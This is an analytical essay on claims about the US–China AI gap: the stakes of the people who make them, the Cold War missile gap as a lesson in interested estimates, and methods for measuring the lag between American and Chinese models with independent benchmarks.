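# Claims about the US–China AI gap and the interests of those who make them

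## What people claim about the US–China AI gap

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and Americans disagree about how large the gap between them is. The American company OpenAI started the current boom with its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and Chinese companies have been catching up since. Congress and the president consider the remaining gap when they decide which chips American companies may sell abroad, how strictly to regulate AI at home, and how much the Pentagon should spend on it.

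A *gap claim* is a public statement about how far the United States is ahead of or behind China in AI. Many people who make gap claims have a *stake* in them, meaning they gain or lose something (sales, a budget, a law, funding, standing) if the public believes them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the incentive in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

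### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can be at the frontier in July and well behind it by September. A *frontier developer* is a company that builds frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes those numbers, so anyone can download and run the model. Outsiders checking a claim about the gap can therefore test the model without the company's help.

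*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, whose best-known seller is the American company Nvidia. A country can have far fewer chips than its rival and still produce models that are nearly as good, so a gap in compute is not the same as a gap in models.

*Export controls* are US rules that limit China's ability to buy or otherwise access advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers them, mainly by requiring licenses. The bureau will probably reject a license application reviewed under a "presumption of denial", but it may approve or reject one under "case-by-case review".

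In *distillation*, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The US government has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). If the accusation is right, some of China's progress depends on American progress, and a small gap would be weaker evidence that China could take the lead.

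Some claims about the gap are less about present products than about which country will first build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Many in Washington believe that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage.

### From the first chip controls to the rules of November 2026

American worry about Chinese AI predates ChatGPT. Transformer traces it to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A handful of later events shaped the present argument.

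On October 7, 2022, the US government announced the first broad export controls on advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military applications. ChatGPT came out the following month. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more.

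In 2023 the Senate began a series of six hearings on the oversight of AI, in which speakers repeatedly warned about China. At the first, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware worried about Chinese AI designed to reinforce the values of the Communist Party. At the third, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, took it for granted that the United States was ahead and asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, argues that industry witnesses laid out this way of thinking and senators then took it up. These two speakers are poor evidence for that order of events, because Coons spoke before Dally.

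In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek cast doubt on that assumption by releasing R1, a model that was more cost-effective than similar American ones. Stock markets around the world reacted sharply. According to Chow, the perceived American lead had shrunk from years to months.

The United States next loosened its controls on chip sales to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" there. Fortune (2025) noted that the H200 was not Nvidia's most advanced product, and Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, reported that the government would take a 25% surcharge and that other American chipmakers could apply too. The Bureau of Industry and Security formalized the change on January 15, 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which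 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lesser power. Among other conditions, a seller may ship to China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they go to China.

On July 17, 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company described it as the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters and performance approaching that of Anthropic's frontier model Fable. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked it third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Within days, Chow wrote that the American lead had apparently shrunk from months to weeks. ABC News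 reported that newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth by mid-September.

In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip export controls further to close a loophole. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in data centers abroad, such as in Malaysia. The new rule requires a license when a data center provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, and adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on November 19, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the government issued the rule. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*,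 connects the resignation to scrutiny of Huang's ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

Within a year, the US government loosened its controls and then tightened them, while the perceived gap mostly narrowed. Its policy therefore supports contradictory conclusions about the gap's true size.

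### Four kinds of gap claim

The boldest claim is that China is ahead, but it is incomplete unless it specifies in what. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. If correct, that figure would show a lead in spending, but not necessarily in the quality of models. Even the July 2026 ranking that was favorable to the Chinese model Kimi K3 placed two American systems above it.

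More often, people claim that China is about to catch up. This is harder to check because it is a forecast, and often a conditional one, in which China will catch up unless some policy is adopted. In a submission to the government quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030, then argued for policies it favored. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that told Californians a bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Such statements combine a claim about the gap with a claim about a remedy, and one can be true while the other is false. People who share the worry propose very different remedies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter chip controls, while David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, took DeepSeek's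 R1 as proof that Trump had been right to repeal his predecessor's order on AI.

Others hold that the United States is safely ahead. President Trump has said that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Tests can check whether the United States leads now, but a current ranking cannot establish that it will stay ahead. One can accept the lead and doubt that it is safe, as Samm Sacks does. She told ABC News that the gap is "narrow and fragile".

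The remaining position is that there is no race. This is mainly a claim about China's aims, so comparing models tests it only indirectly. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. Rendall and colleagues judge, more cautiously, that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the claim, that the story of a race between the two countries began as "a fiction" and that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

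Any of this could be true even if a Chinese model were only weeks behind the best American one. Companies can compete hard for customers even if their government has no plan to reach AGI first. They can also have different goals from their government. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, have said they are pursuing AGI. So the claim that there is no race does not imply that there is no threat of being overtaken.

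### Who makes the claims, and what they could gain

Five groups make most of the claims that later sections examine.

| Group | Examples | What it could gain if people believe its claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Nvidia | Permission to sell to a very large market |
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Lighter regulation, public support for data centers, or limits on Chinese rivals |
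| The congressional commission | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Attention and standing for its reports on China |
| Defense bodies and officials | The Pentagon, with contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI | Larger budgets and more contracts |
| Policy advocates | Think tanks, campaign groups, political action committees | Funding, influence, and the laws they favor |

The groups disagree about policy, and nearly every measure has advocates working for and against it. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger ones, while Anthropic has asked for them. The commission went further than most in 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The advocates' critics have backers too. Transformer, which describes many of these interests, discloses that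 its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that under its earlier name funded some of the research groups behind the Biden administration's approach to chips.

*Threat inflation* means presenting a rival as more dangerous than the available evidence supports. The best-known American case is the missile gap of 1957 to 1961, a claimed Soviet lead that did not exist. People can also have a stake in the opposite error, presenting a rival as less dangerous than the evidence supports. For example, a company that wants to sell chips to China benefits if Americans feel secure.

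Both errors are dangerous. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would put pressure on safety standards and could make war more likely, so exaggerating a rival's progress may help create a real threat. They also count being overtaken by a rival among the dangers. They note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, which makes both errors easier to make.

Having a stake does not make a claim false. Moonshot had a commercial reason to say that Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's best model, and a company that compares models then ranked it third in the world. A ranking doesn't show how far apart models are, so the claim that it was close still needed checking. The report that the American lead had shrunk to weeks appeared in the *South China Morning Post*. Alibaba owns the newspaper and made one of the new Chinese models behind the story, as Chow's article discloses. This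 ownership is a good reason to look for another measurement, but it is not evidence about the size of the gap. Some people with a stake are also sincere, as Transformer concedes of those who promote the idea of a race, but sincerity doesn't show whether they are right.

What a stake does justify is a check, and the check has four steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be wrong. "China is winning" has to become a statement about a particular thing, such as the best available models or the supply of chips, at a particular date. Any remedy that comes attached should be set aside for the moment.
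2. Measure it against tests by people who do not profit from the answer. For models the most useful quantity is the *lag*, the time between the leader first reaching a level of performance and the rival first reaching it. This step comes before any look at motives, so that suspicion of the speaker does not color the reading of the numbers.
3. Identify the stake: what the claimant would gain or lose if people believed the claim, and how much.
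4. Test whether the claim follows the stake. It is a bad sign if a claimant's account of the gap changes when its interests change and the evidence has not. A *statement against interest*, one that would cost its maker something if people believed it, deserves more trust on that account, though it too can be mistaken.

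## How interested estimates produced the missile gap

The missile gap concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. In 1961 better intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had almost no ICBMs ready to fire. The US government has since declassified many of its estimates from those years, including the disagreements between agencies, so anyone can compare what each agency forecast with what it stood to gain and with what turned out to be true. Such a comparison is rarely possible with claims about AI.

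Most of these documents are *National Intelligence Estimates*, the formal joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies. The director of central intelligence submitted them, and an agency that disagreed could record a dissent. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had an intelligence branch that took part, and each service also needed money for its own weapons.

The agencies had already made a similar mistake about bombers. In 1955 they forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). In February 1960 they expected 135 by the middle of that year, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

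### Four launches and a forecast of 500 missiles

On August 27, 1957, the newspaper Pravda printed *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test*, in which TASS, the Soviet state news agency, reported a successful launch. On October 4, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* calls the satellite launch a "psychological shock to the American public". Sputnik was harmless, but American analysts estimated that its rocket was about as powerful as an ICBM.

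In November a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret study, known as the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman. The panel warned that Soviet ICBMs might threaten the American bomber force by about 1959 and urged much higher spending on missiles and civilian shelters. Its warnings soon reached the newspapers.

The intelligence agencies revised their own forecast in December. *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a CIA briefing paper, had forecast the first operational Soviet ICBMs for 1960 or 1961. *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a CIA special estimate numbered SNIE 11-10-57, forecast up to ten between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It projected that the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, which would be between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

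The analysts had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles, without basing the figure on evidence about Soviet plans. They then judged how soon the Soviet Union could have that many. This was an estimate of Soviet capacity, but because they also believed that the Soviet Union would build up its force as rapidly as possible, they were in effect forecasting what it would do.

The analysts had seen four launches from the new Soviet test range, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought that the other two were also mainly satellite tests and that ICBM flight tests had not yet begun. The analysts still had good reason to respect Soviet rocketry in general, since Soviet crews had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since mid-1953 with very few apparent failures in flight. But that record revealed much less about how many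 ICBMs Soviet leaders would choose to buy than about what Soviet engineers could do.

### How the projections shrank

By February 1960 most of the agencies no longer believed the Soviets were running a crash program. In that month's estimate (NIE 11-8-59) they forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, 250 to 350 in mid-1962 and 350 to 450 in mid-1963.

In August 1960 the US intelligence agencies re-examined all the evidence for the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They could not positively identify any operational launching site, and they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing long-range missiles. Because they could not agree on a forecast, they drew up three illustrative Soviet programs, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, and each agency said where in that range it placed the real one. The Army and Navy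 chose the smallest program, the Air Force chose the largest, and the director of central intelligence chose the one in between.

Ten months later, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (NIE 11-8-61, 1961) lowered the main estimate for mid-1961 to 50 to 100 launchers. The agencies still could not confirm the location of any launching site outside the test range. They said their estimate rested mainly on their "sense of the tempo of the program" and on a guess at how much they had missed.

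They revised the estimate again that September. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (NIE 11-8/1-61, 1961) gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The declassified version omits much about the sources, but the most important was Corona, a series of American spy satellites that had begun returning film in August 1960. The agencies now believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs. Many of the places where they had suspected missiles had none.

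Even the September range was too high. The Soviet Union had about four operational ICBM launchers, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, not counting those at its test range. The table shows the agencies' estimates for mid-1961 at each stage. The figures for August 1960 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum written the following May.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
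|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500, at some time between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Agreed with the main estimate |
| **Actual launchers** | **About 4** | | |

The 1957 figure is for missiles with trained crews at finished sites, and the later figures are for launchers or the missiles on them. The September figure is for that month, except for the Air Force's, which is for a different date.

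In an annex, the CIA's June estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), described the first Soviet ICBM as twice as bulky as the American Atlas. The missile probably had to travel long distances by rail, and each one needed at least five large rail tank cars' worth of propellant at its launch site. The intelligence agencies therefore knew in June that the missile was very awkward, but they did not see that this gave the Soviet Union a reason to wait for a better one. In September they concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and concentrate on a successor, a choice that nobody could have worked out from the capacity of Soviet factories.

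The agencies did not exaggerate everything. In June they expected that the Soviet Union would very soon have about 250 to 300 medium-range missiles ready to launch, enough to threaten much of Europe, and the new evidence in September supported that figure. They had much better information about these missiles because Soviet crews had been testing them for years.

### What each service stood to gain

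The June 1961 estimate shows most clearly how the agencies differed. The Air Force said the Soviet Union had at least 120 launchers, and quite possibly more. The State Department's intelligence director thought it probably had 75 to 125. The main estimate was 50 to 100, and the Army and Navy thought there were no more than a few.

The agencies disagreed even more about the future. For mid-1964, the Air Force forecast about 850 Soviet launchers, while the main estimate was 200 to 400 and the Army and Navy's was 150 to 300. The Air Force also projected about 1,450 for 1966, a year for which the majority declined to give a number. The same thing had happened in February 1960, when the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the other agencies' range, but its figure for mid-1963 was 640, far above their 350 to 450.

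Military budgets depend most on distant forecasts, because a missile that Congress funds today is deployed years later. These forecasts are also the least constrained by evidence. A military service that skewed its estimates to win money would therefore disagree with the others most about the distant future, but so would one that honestly took a darker view of Soviet aims.

The Air Force had a great deal to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet force, because it operated the country's long-range bombers and all of its ICBMs and could use the estimate to argue for more of both. Gresham, a writer on military history, reports that Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in January 1961, wanted to match the size of the next American ICBM force to the Soviet one, so a higher Soviet estimate would directly justify more American missiles. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic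 Air Command, which controlled the bombers and ICBMs, was pressing for some 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built.

Gresham also writes that the national estimates of 1960 and 1961 reflected the command's inflated numbers. The documents support this better for 1960 than for 1961. In August 1960, the Air Force's preferred program was one of the three in the main text. The State Department and the Joint Staff placed the actual Soviet program between it and the middle one, and towards the high side through 1961. In June 1961, the main estimate was well below the Air Force's figures, and the Air Force had to put them in a dissent.

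The Air Force was still arguing for more weapons when the count of Soviet missiles fell sharply. *September 1961*, the Office of the Historian's list of government papers, includes a September 18 memorandum in which General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's chief of staff, made recommendations on long-range nuclear forces for 1963 to 1967. Three days later, the agencies issued their revised count, from which the Air Force dissented. The timing doesn't prove that the budget shaped the dissent.

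The Army's and Navy's low figures are harder to explain by interest. Both services competed with the Air Force for money, and a low estimate of the Soviet ICBM force weakened the Air Force's case. But a high estimate could also have helped them, by strengthening the case for their own programs. The Navy was putting its Polaris missiles on submarines, which Soviet ICBMs could not target as they could an air base, and the Army was developing Nike Zeus, a system for shooting down incoming missiles.

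The Army had also given a reason for its doubts that did not depend on anyone's budget. When the other agencies said in August 1960 that they had too little direct evidence, the Army's intelligence chief replied that much of the evidence was negative. Analysts had looked for signs of deployment and not found them. He warned that dismissing this evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, though his own side's forecast of 50 launchers was still far too high.

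The State Department does not fit the pattern. It had no missiles to buy and no obvious budget to protect, yet its June 1961 figures were higher than the majority's. Its intelligence director, who may have been too cautious, wanted policymakers to know the largest force the Soviet Union could possibly have, which he put at 200 launchers.

### How the higher figures reached the public

The estimates were top secret, so voters heard about Soviet missiles mainly from politicians and journalists. One of the most persistent was Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri who had been the first secretary of the Air Force. In 1958 he told the CIA and Eisenhower that the official estimates were too low. One of his informants was Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become a vice president of Convair, which made the Atlas missile and would gain from a larger order. Symington sought the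 Democratic nomination for president in 1960.

Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate about the gap in August 1958 and made it a theme of his winning campaign two years later. The columnist Joseph Alsop went further in August 1958, accusing the administration of "gross untruth concerning the national defense of the U.S.", according to International Policy Digest's *Cyber Weapons Gap*.

The critics could produce alarming figures without inventing them, by comparing the number of missiles the Soviet Union was thought able to build with the number the United States planned to build. This method would produce a gap even if the estimate of Soviet capacity was accurate, because it counted Soviet potential rather than Soviet plans.

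Eisenhower had evidence against the missile gap that he could not use in public. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, but publishing what they found would have meant admitting that the United States was violating Soviet airspace and revealing how much the planes could see. He had good reasons to doubt the gap, but he could not prove that it did not exist, because the planes had photographed only part of the country. In February 1960, his own intelligence agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have 140 or more ICBMs by mid-1961. International Policy Digest therefore overstates the case when it says he knew from the flights that the gap was fictional. On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, which exposed the secret and ended the flights before they had settled the question.

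Eisenhower also had reasons for calm other than the missile count. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, credits him and two of his defense secretaries with a more sophisticated understanding of the nuclear balance than many of their critics had. The United States had a very large bomber force, and according to the CIA's February 1960 estimate, the Soviet Union probably knew it could not prevent its own nuclear devastation. Most of the agencies thought this would remain true even if the Soviets had 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. People who talked about the gap were judging the whole nuclear balance by one kind of weapon.

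In February 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no missile gap. He thought the briefing was private, and the White House disowned the remark. His statement went against the administration's interest, since Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, and it turned out to be correct.

### Explanations that compete with interest

The services' interests help explain why some estimates were higher than others, and may explain why the public heard so much about the highest ones. But they don't explain why all the estimates were too high, so something else must have misled all the forecasters. In August 1960 the Air Force's forecast for the following summer was about 50 times too high. The CIA didn't buy missiles, yet its forecast was almost 40 times too high, and even the Army and Navy's was about 12 times too high.

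Missing information is the most obvious possible explanation. The Soviet Union hid even routine facts about its missiles. According to the annex to the CIA's June 1961 estimate, it moved equipment at night, harassed Western observers and used a system of false addresses to disguise where missile crews were stationed. In September, after satellite pictures arrived, the main estimate was about three quarters lower than it had been a little over three months earlier, which is strong evidence that the missing information mattered.

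Ignorance alone should have produced errors in both directions, though, and it did not force anyone to guess high. British analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence, perhaps the same, and their estimates of the Soviet ICBM program were more accurate. They started from different assumptions. (Their assumptions were no better in general, since they did relatively badly on medium-range missiles for most of the period.)

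The American assumptions tended towards the worst case. When the agencies had no sites to count, they estimated how many missiles a factory could make and how many the Soviet Union would need. The annex to the June estimate includes the first calculation, for one large factory that the analysts had not been able to identify. The factory could reach a peak of 10 to 15 ICBMs a month by about mid-1960 and, if all went well, would have made some 200 to 300 by mid-1961. The analysts knew that some of these would be used for tests and space launches.

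The analysts calculated Soviet needs by listing the American targets that the Soviet Union might want to destroy and working out how many missiles that would take. About 50 launchers, for example, would be enough to threaten the 25 largest American metropolitan areas, and about 200 might severely damage both the bomber bases and the less protected missile sites. They admitted that their results depended heavily on their assumptions and that they "had to use US criteria" for which targets were worth attacking and how much damage was enough.

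The Strategy Bridge calls this habit mirror-imaging, in which analysts attribute their own country's preferences and abilities to the adversary. It blames the same habit for the bomber forecast of 1955, saying that analysts presumed the Soviet Union would want a large fleet of intercontinental bombers because the United States relied on one. Analysts could make this mistake without being dishonest or having a budget to protect. Mirror-imaging also explains the error that all the agencies shared, which their interests do not explain.

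The analysts also almost never considered that Soviet programs might be reactions to American ones, according to *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of its work on the Soviet Union. An exaggerated estimate could have partly come true if it led the United States to build more missiles and the Soviet Union built more in reply.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted Americans to believe he had many missiles, and in January 1959 he announced that "series production" had begun. American analysts tended to take such statements seriously. In December 1957 they had noted that Soviet claims of this type were generally based on real performance or assured capability, which was true of the claim at issue then.

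By June 1961, a normally reliable clandestine source had reported that senior Soviet missile officers dismissed claims of "hundreds" of ICBMs as "idle talk" meant to impress the West. The agencies put this in a footnote to the annex. They had some excuse, since the same officers said the Soviet Union would eventually build such a force. Bluffing probably pushed every estimate up, but it can't explain why agencies that heard the same boasts disagreed so much about them.

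The Air Force's officers may have believed their own figures. People can sincerely reason towards the conclusion that suits them, usually by examining unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The Air Force's record looks much like this. Its figure for mid-1961 fell in response to the evidence, from 200 to 120 and then to about 50, but each time by a smaller proportion than the main estimate did.

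The arguments behind the figure also changed. In February 1960 the Air Force argued mainly that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build accordingly. In June 1961 it added that Soviet secrecy was extreme and that American intelligence had little coverage of large suspect areas, so it treated the lack of sightings as a reason to suppose there were more missiles. By September the coverage was much better, and the Air Force now argued that the Soviet Union must have deployed its first ICBM in substantial numbers because the missile had been available early and performed well.

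The record supports the claim that the Air Force's estimates leaned toward its interests, but it does not establish that anyone lied. An officer who sincerely feared a Soviet attack could have written the same dissents as one who wanted a bigger budget. The motive matters for an accusation of deception, but it hardly matters for judging the forecast, because the figure was too high either way.

Thielmann's article presents the missile gap as an example of how election politics can harm threat assessment. The secret estimates were wrong but full of caveats and dissents, almost none of which reached the public. A voter in 1960 could not have learned that the government had not found a single operational Soviet launch site.

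### Who compares AI with the missile gap

Several writers have compared claims about Chinese technology to the missile gap. International Policy Digest made the comparison with Chinese cyber weapons, and *Do We Have an AI Gap*, a commentary on the technology site Techstrong.ai, makes it with AI. The commentary responds to a senator's concern about Chinese dominance in AI by recalling how talk of missiles helped to "justify massive defense budgets". It adds that the money had been spent by the time historians doubted the gap. The commentary fairly describes how people used the missile gap, but it leaves out the honest errors, which were large. A resemblance in rhetoric also cannot show whether a claim about AI is wrong.

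Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is a more interesting witness because he has held a stake himself, having set up and led two of the Pentagon's AI organizations, Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), he told a Senate forum that he firmly rejected the idea that the United States had "lost" the AI race against China. In his experience, the Chinese military was having much the same trouble as the Pentagon in adopting AI on a large scale.

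He described a similar danger, though he did not mention the missile gap. He said that exaggerated claims about AI and uncertainty about other countries' military progress were feeding a cycle of mutual suspicion. Leaders in each country were convinced that the other was rapidly building AI-enabled military systems, and both might rush out untested and unsafe systems. He recommended talks between the two governments.

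In the same testimony, Shanahan asked for a substantial increase in the Pentagon's AI funding. A claim that China had already won would have helped that request, so his rejection of that claim was at least partly a statement against interest. He also wanted the intelligence agencies to produce continuously updated comparisons of the United States with China and Russia, covering the technology, its funding and how each military was organizing to use it.

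## Restating a gap claim and checking it against independent tests

Nobody can test a headline such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) until someone works out what it means. The article appeared on July 17, within a day of Kimi K3's release, and its evidence came from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June. These results show that a Chinese company led at one kind of programming and had overtaken a recent American flagship, but not that the best Chinese model was as good as the best American one overall.

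### Making a claim specific enough to test

The choice of quantity matters most. "AI" could mean a country's best model, its best open-weight model, its supply of chips, how many people use its models, or what its armed forces do with them, and a country can be ahead on one of these while behind on another. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on December 3 an American model led overall, but the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one. America was therefore behind in open-weight models, but that did not mean it was behind in AI as a whole. Independent testers have mostly measured models. Outsiders cannot run benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) on an army's systems, though tests of hacking ability have some bearing on military use.

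A claim also needs a date, because new models are released so often that the claim can be outdated within weeks. It should also specify whether unavailable models count. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60 on its index, but Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, and the best model people could use was Opus 4.8, at 56. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the two leading open-weight models, scored 44, so it was 16 points behind if Fable 5 is included and 12 if it isn't.

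A forecast needs a second date, the one by which it is supposed to come true.

Restated this way, the Axios headline becomes "On July 17, 2026, the best publicly available Chinese model did at least as well as the best publicly available American model across a broad set of tests." That was false by a small margin. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol between them.

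### How to calculate the lag

The lag is a difference between two dates:

> lag at score *s* = date the rival first reaches *s* − date the leader first reached *s*

Once the rival has reached a score, the lag at that score is fixed. But people usually want to know how far behind the rival is today, which is a slightly different quantity:

> current lag = today's date − date the leader first reached the rival's best score so far

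The current lag grows by a day every day until the trailing side releases a better model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, Raschka put it 64 days behind. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed.

A small gap in points can be a large one in months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. On November 6, 2025, when Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, the scores were as follows:

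- The best American model, GPT-5 Pro, had 150.3.
- The best Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, had about 145.
- The first American model to pass 145 was OpenAI's o3, on April 16, 2025.

China was thus about 5 points behind, or between 3% and 4% of the American score. In time, it was 204 days behind, or nearly seven months. Both figures come from the same scores, but a person who wants the gap to sound small will quote the percentage. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

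With its margin of error, Epoch AI's score for Kimi K2 Thinking ranges from about 143 to 147. American models passed those levels at different times, so the lag could have been from about four to seven months.

The same number of points can also represent different amounts of time. Epoch AI found that the best scores rose by 14 points a year once companies began releasing reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. A 7-point gap therefore represents six months of progress at the faster pace and fourteen months at the slower one. This conversion is rough because the best scores rise in jumps, so looking up when models reached each score is more accurate than dividing by an average pace.

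The gap between two models' scores can change when the tests change, even if the models stay the same. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 60 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 54. By mid-June, the company had changed the tests in its index and scored the same two models at 55 and 43, doubling the gap from 6 points to 12.

### What independent testers have found

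Epoch AI has the longest comparison of the two countries. Every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government tests AI models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI (2025) called the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. The following spring, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

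Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

> *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The center found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

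The size of the gap varied widely between tests. DeepSeek V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests and tied with it on one of them. It trailed by much more on two unpublished tests. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. Someone who wanted to report that China had caught up could have cited only the mathematics results.

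DeepSeek's own choice of tests made its model look much better than the center's tests did. DeepSeek's published results put V4 about level with American models released some two months earlier. The center, which chose its tests before seeing any results, placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The center also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public science test, so a mistake in how it ran the model is unlikely to explain the difference.

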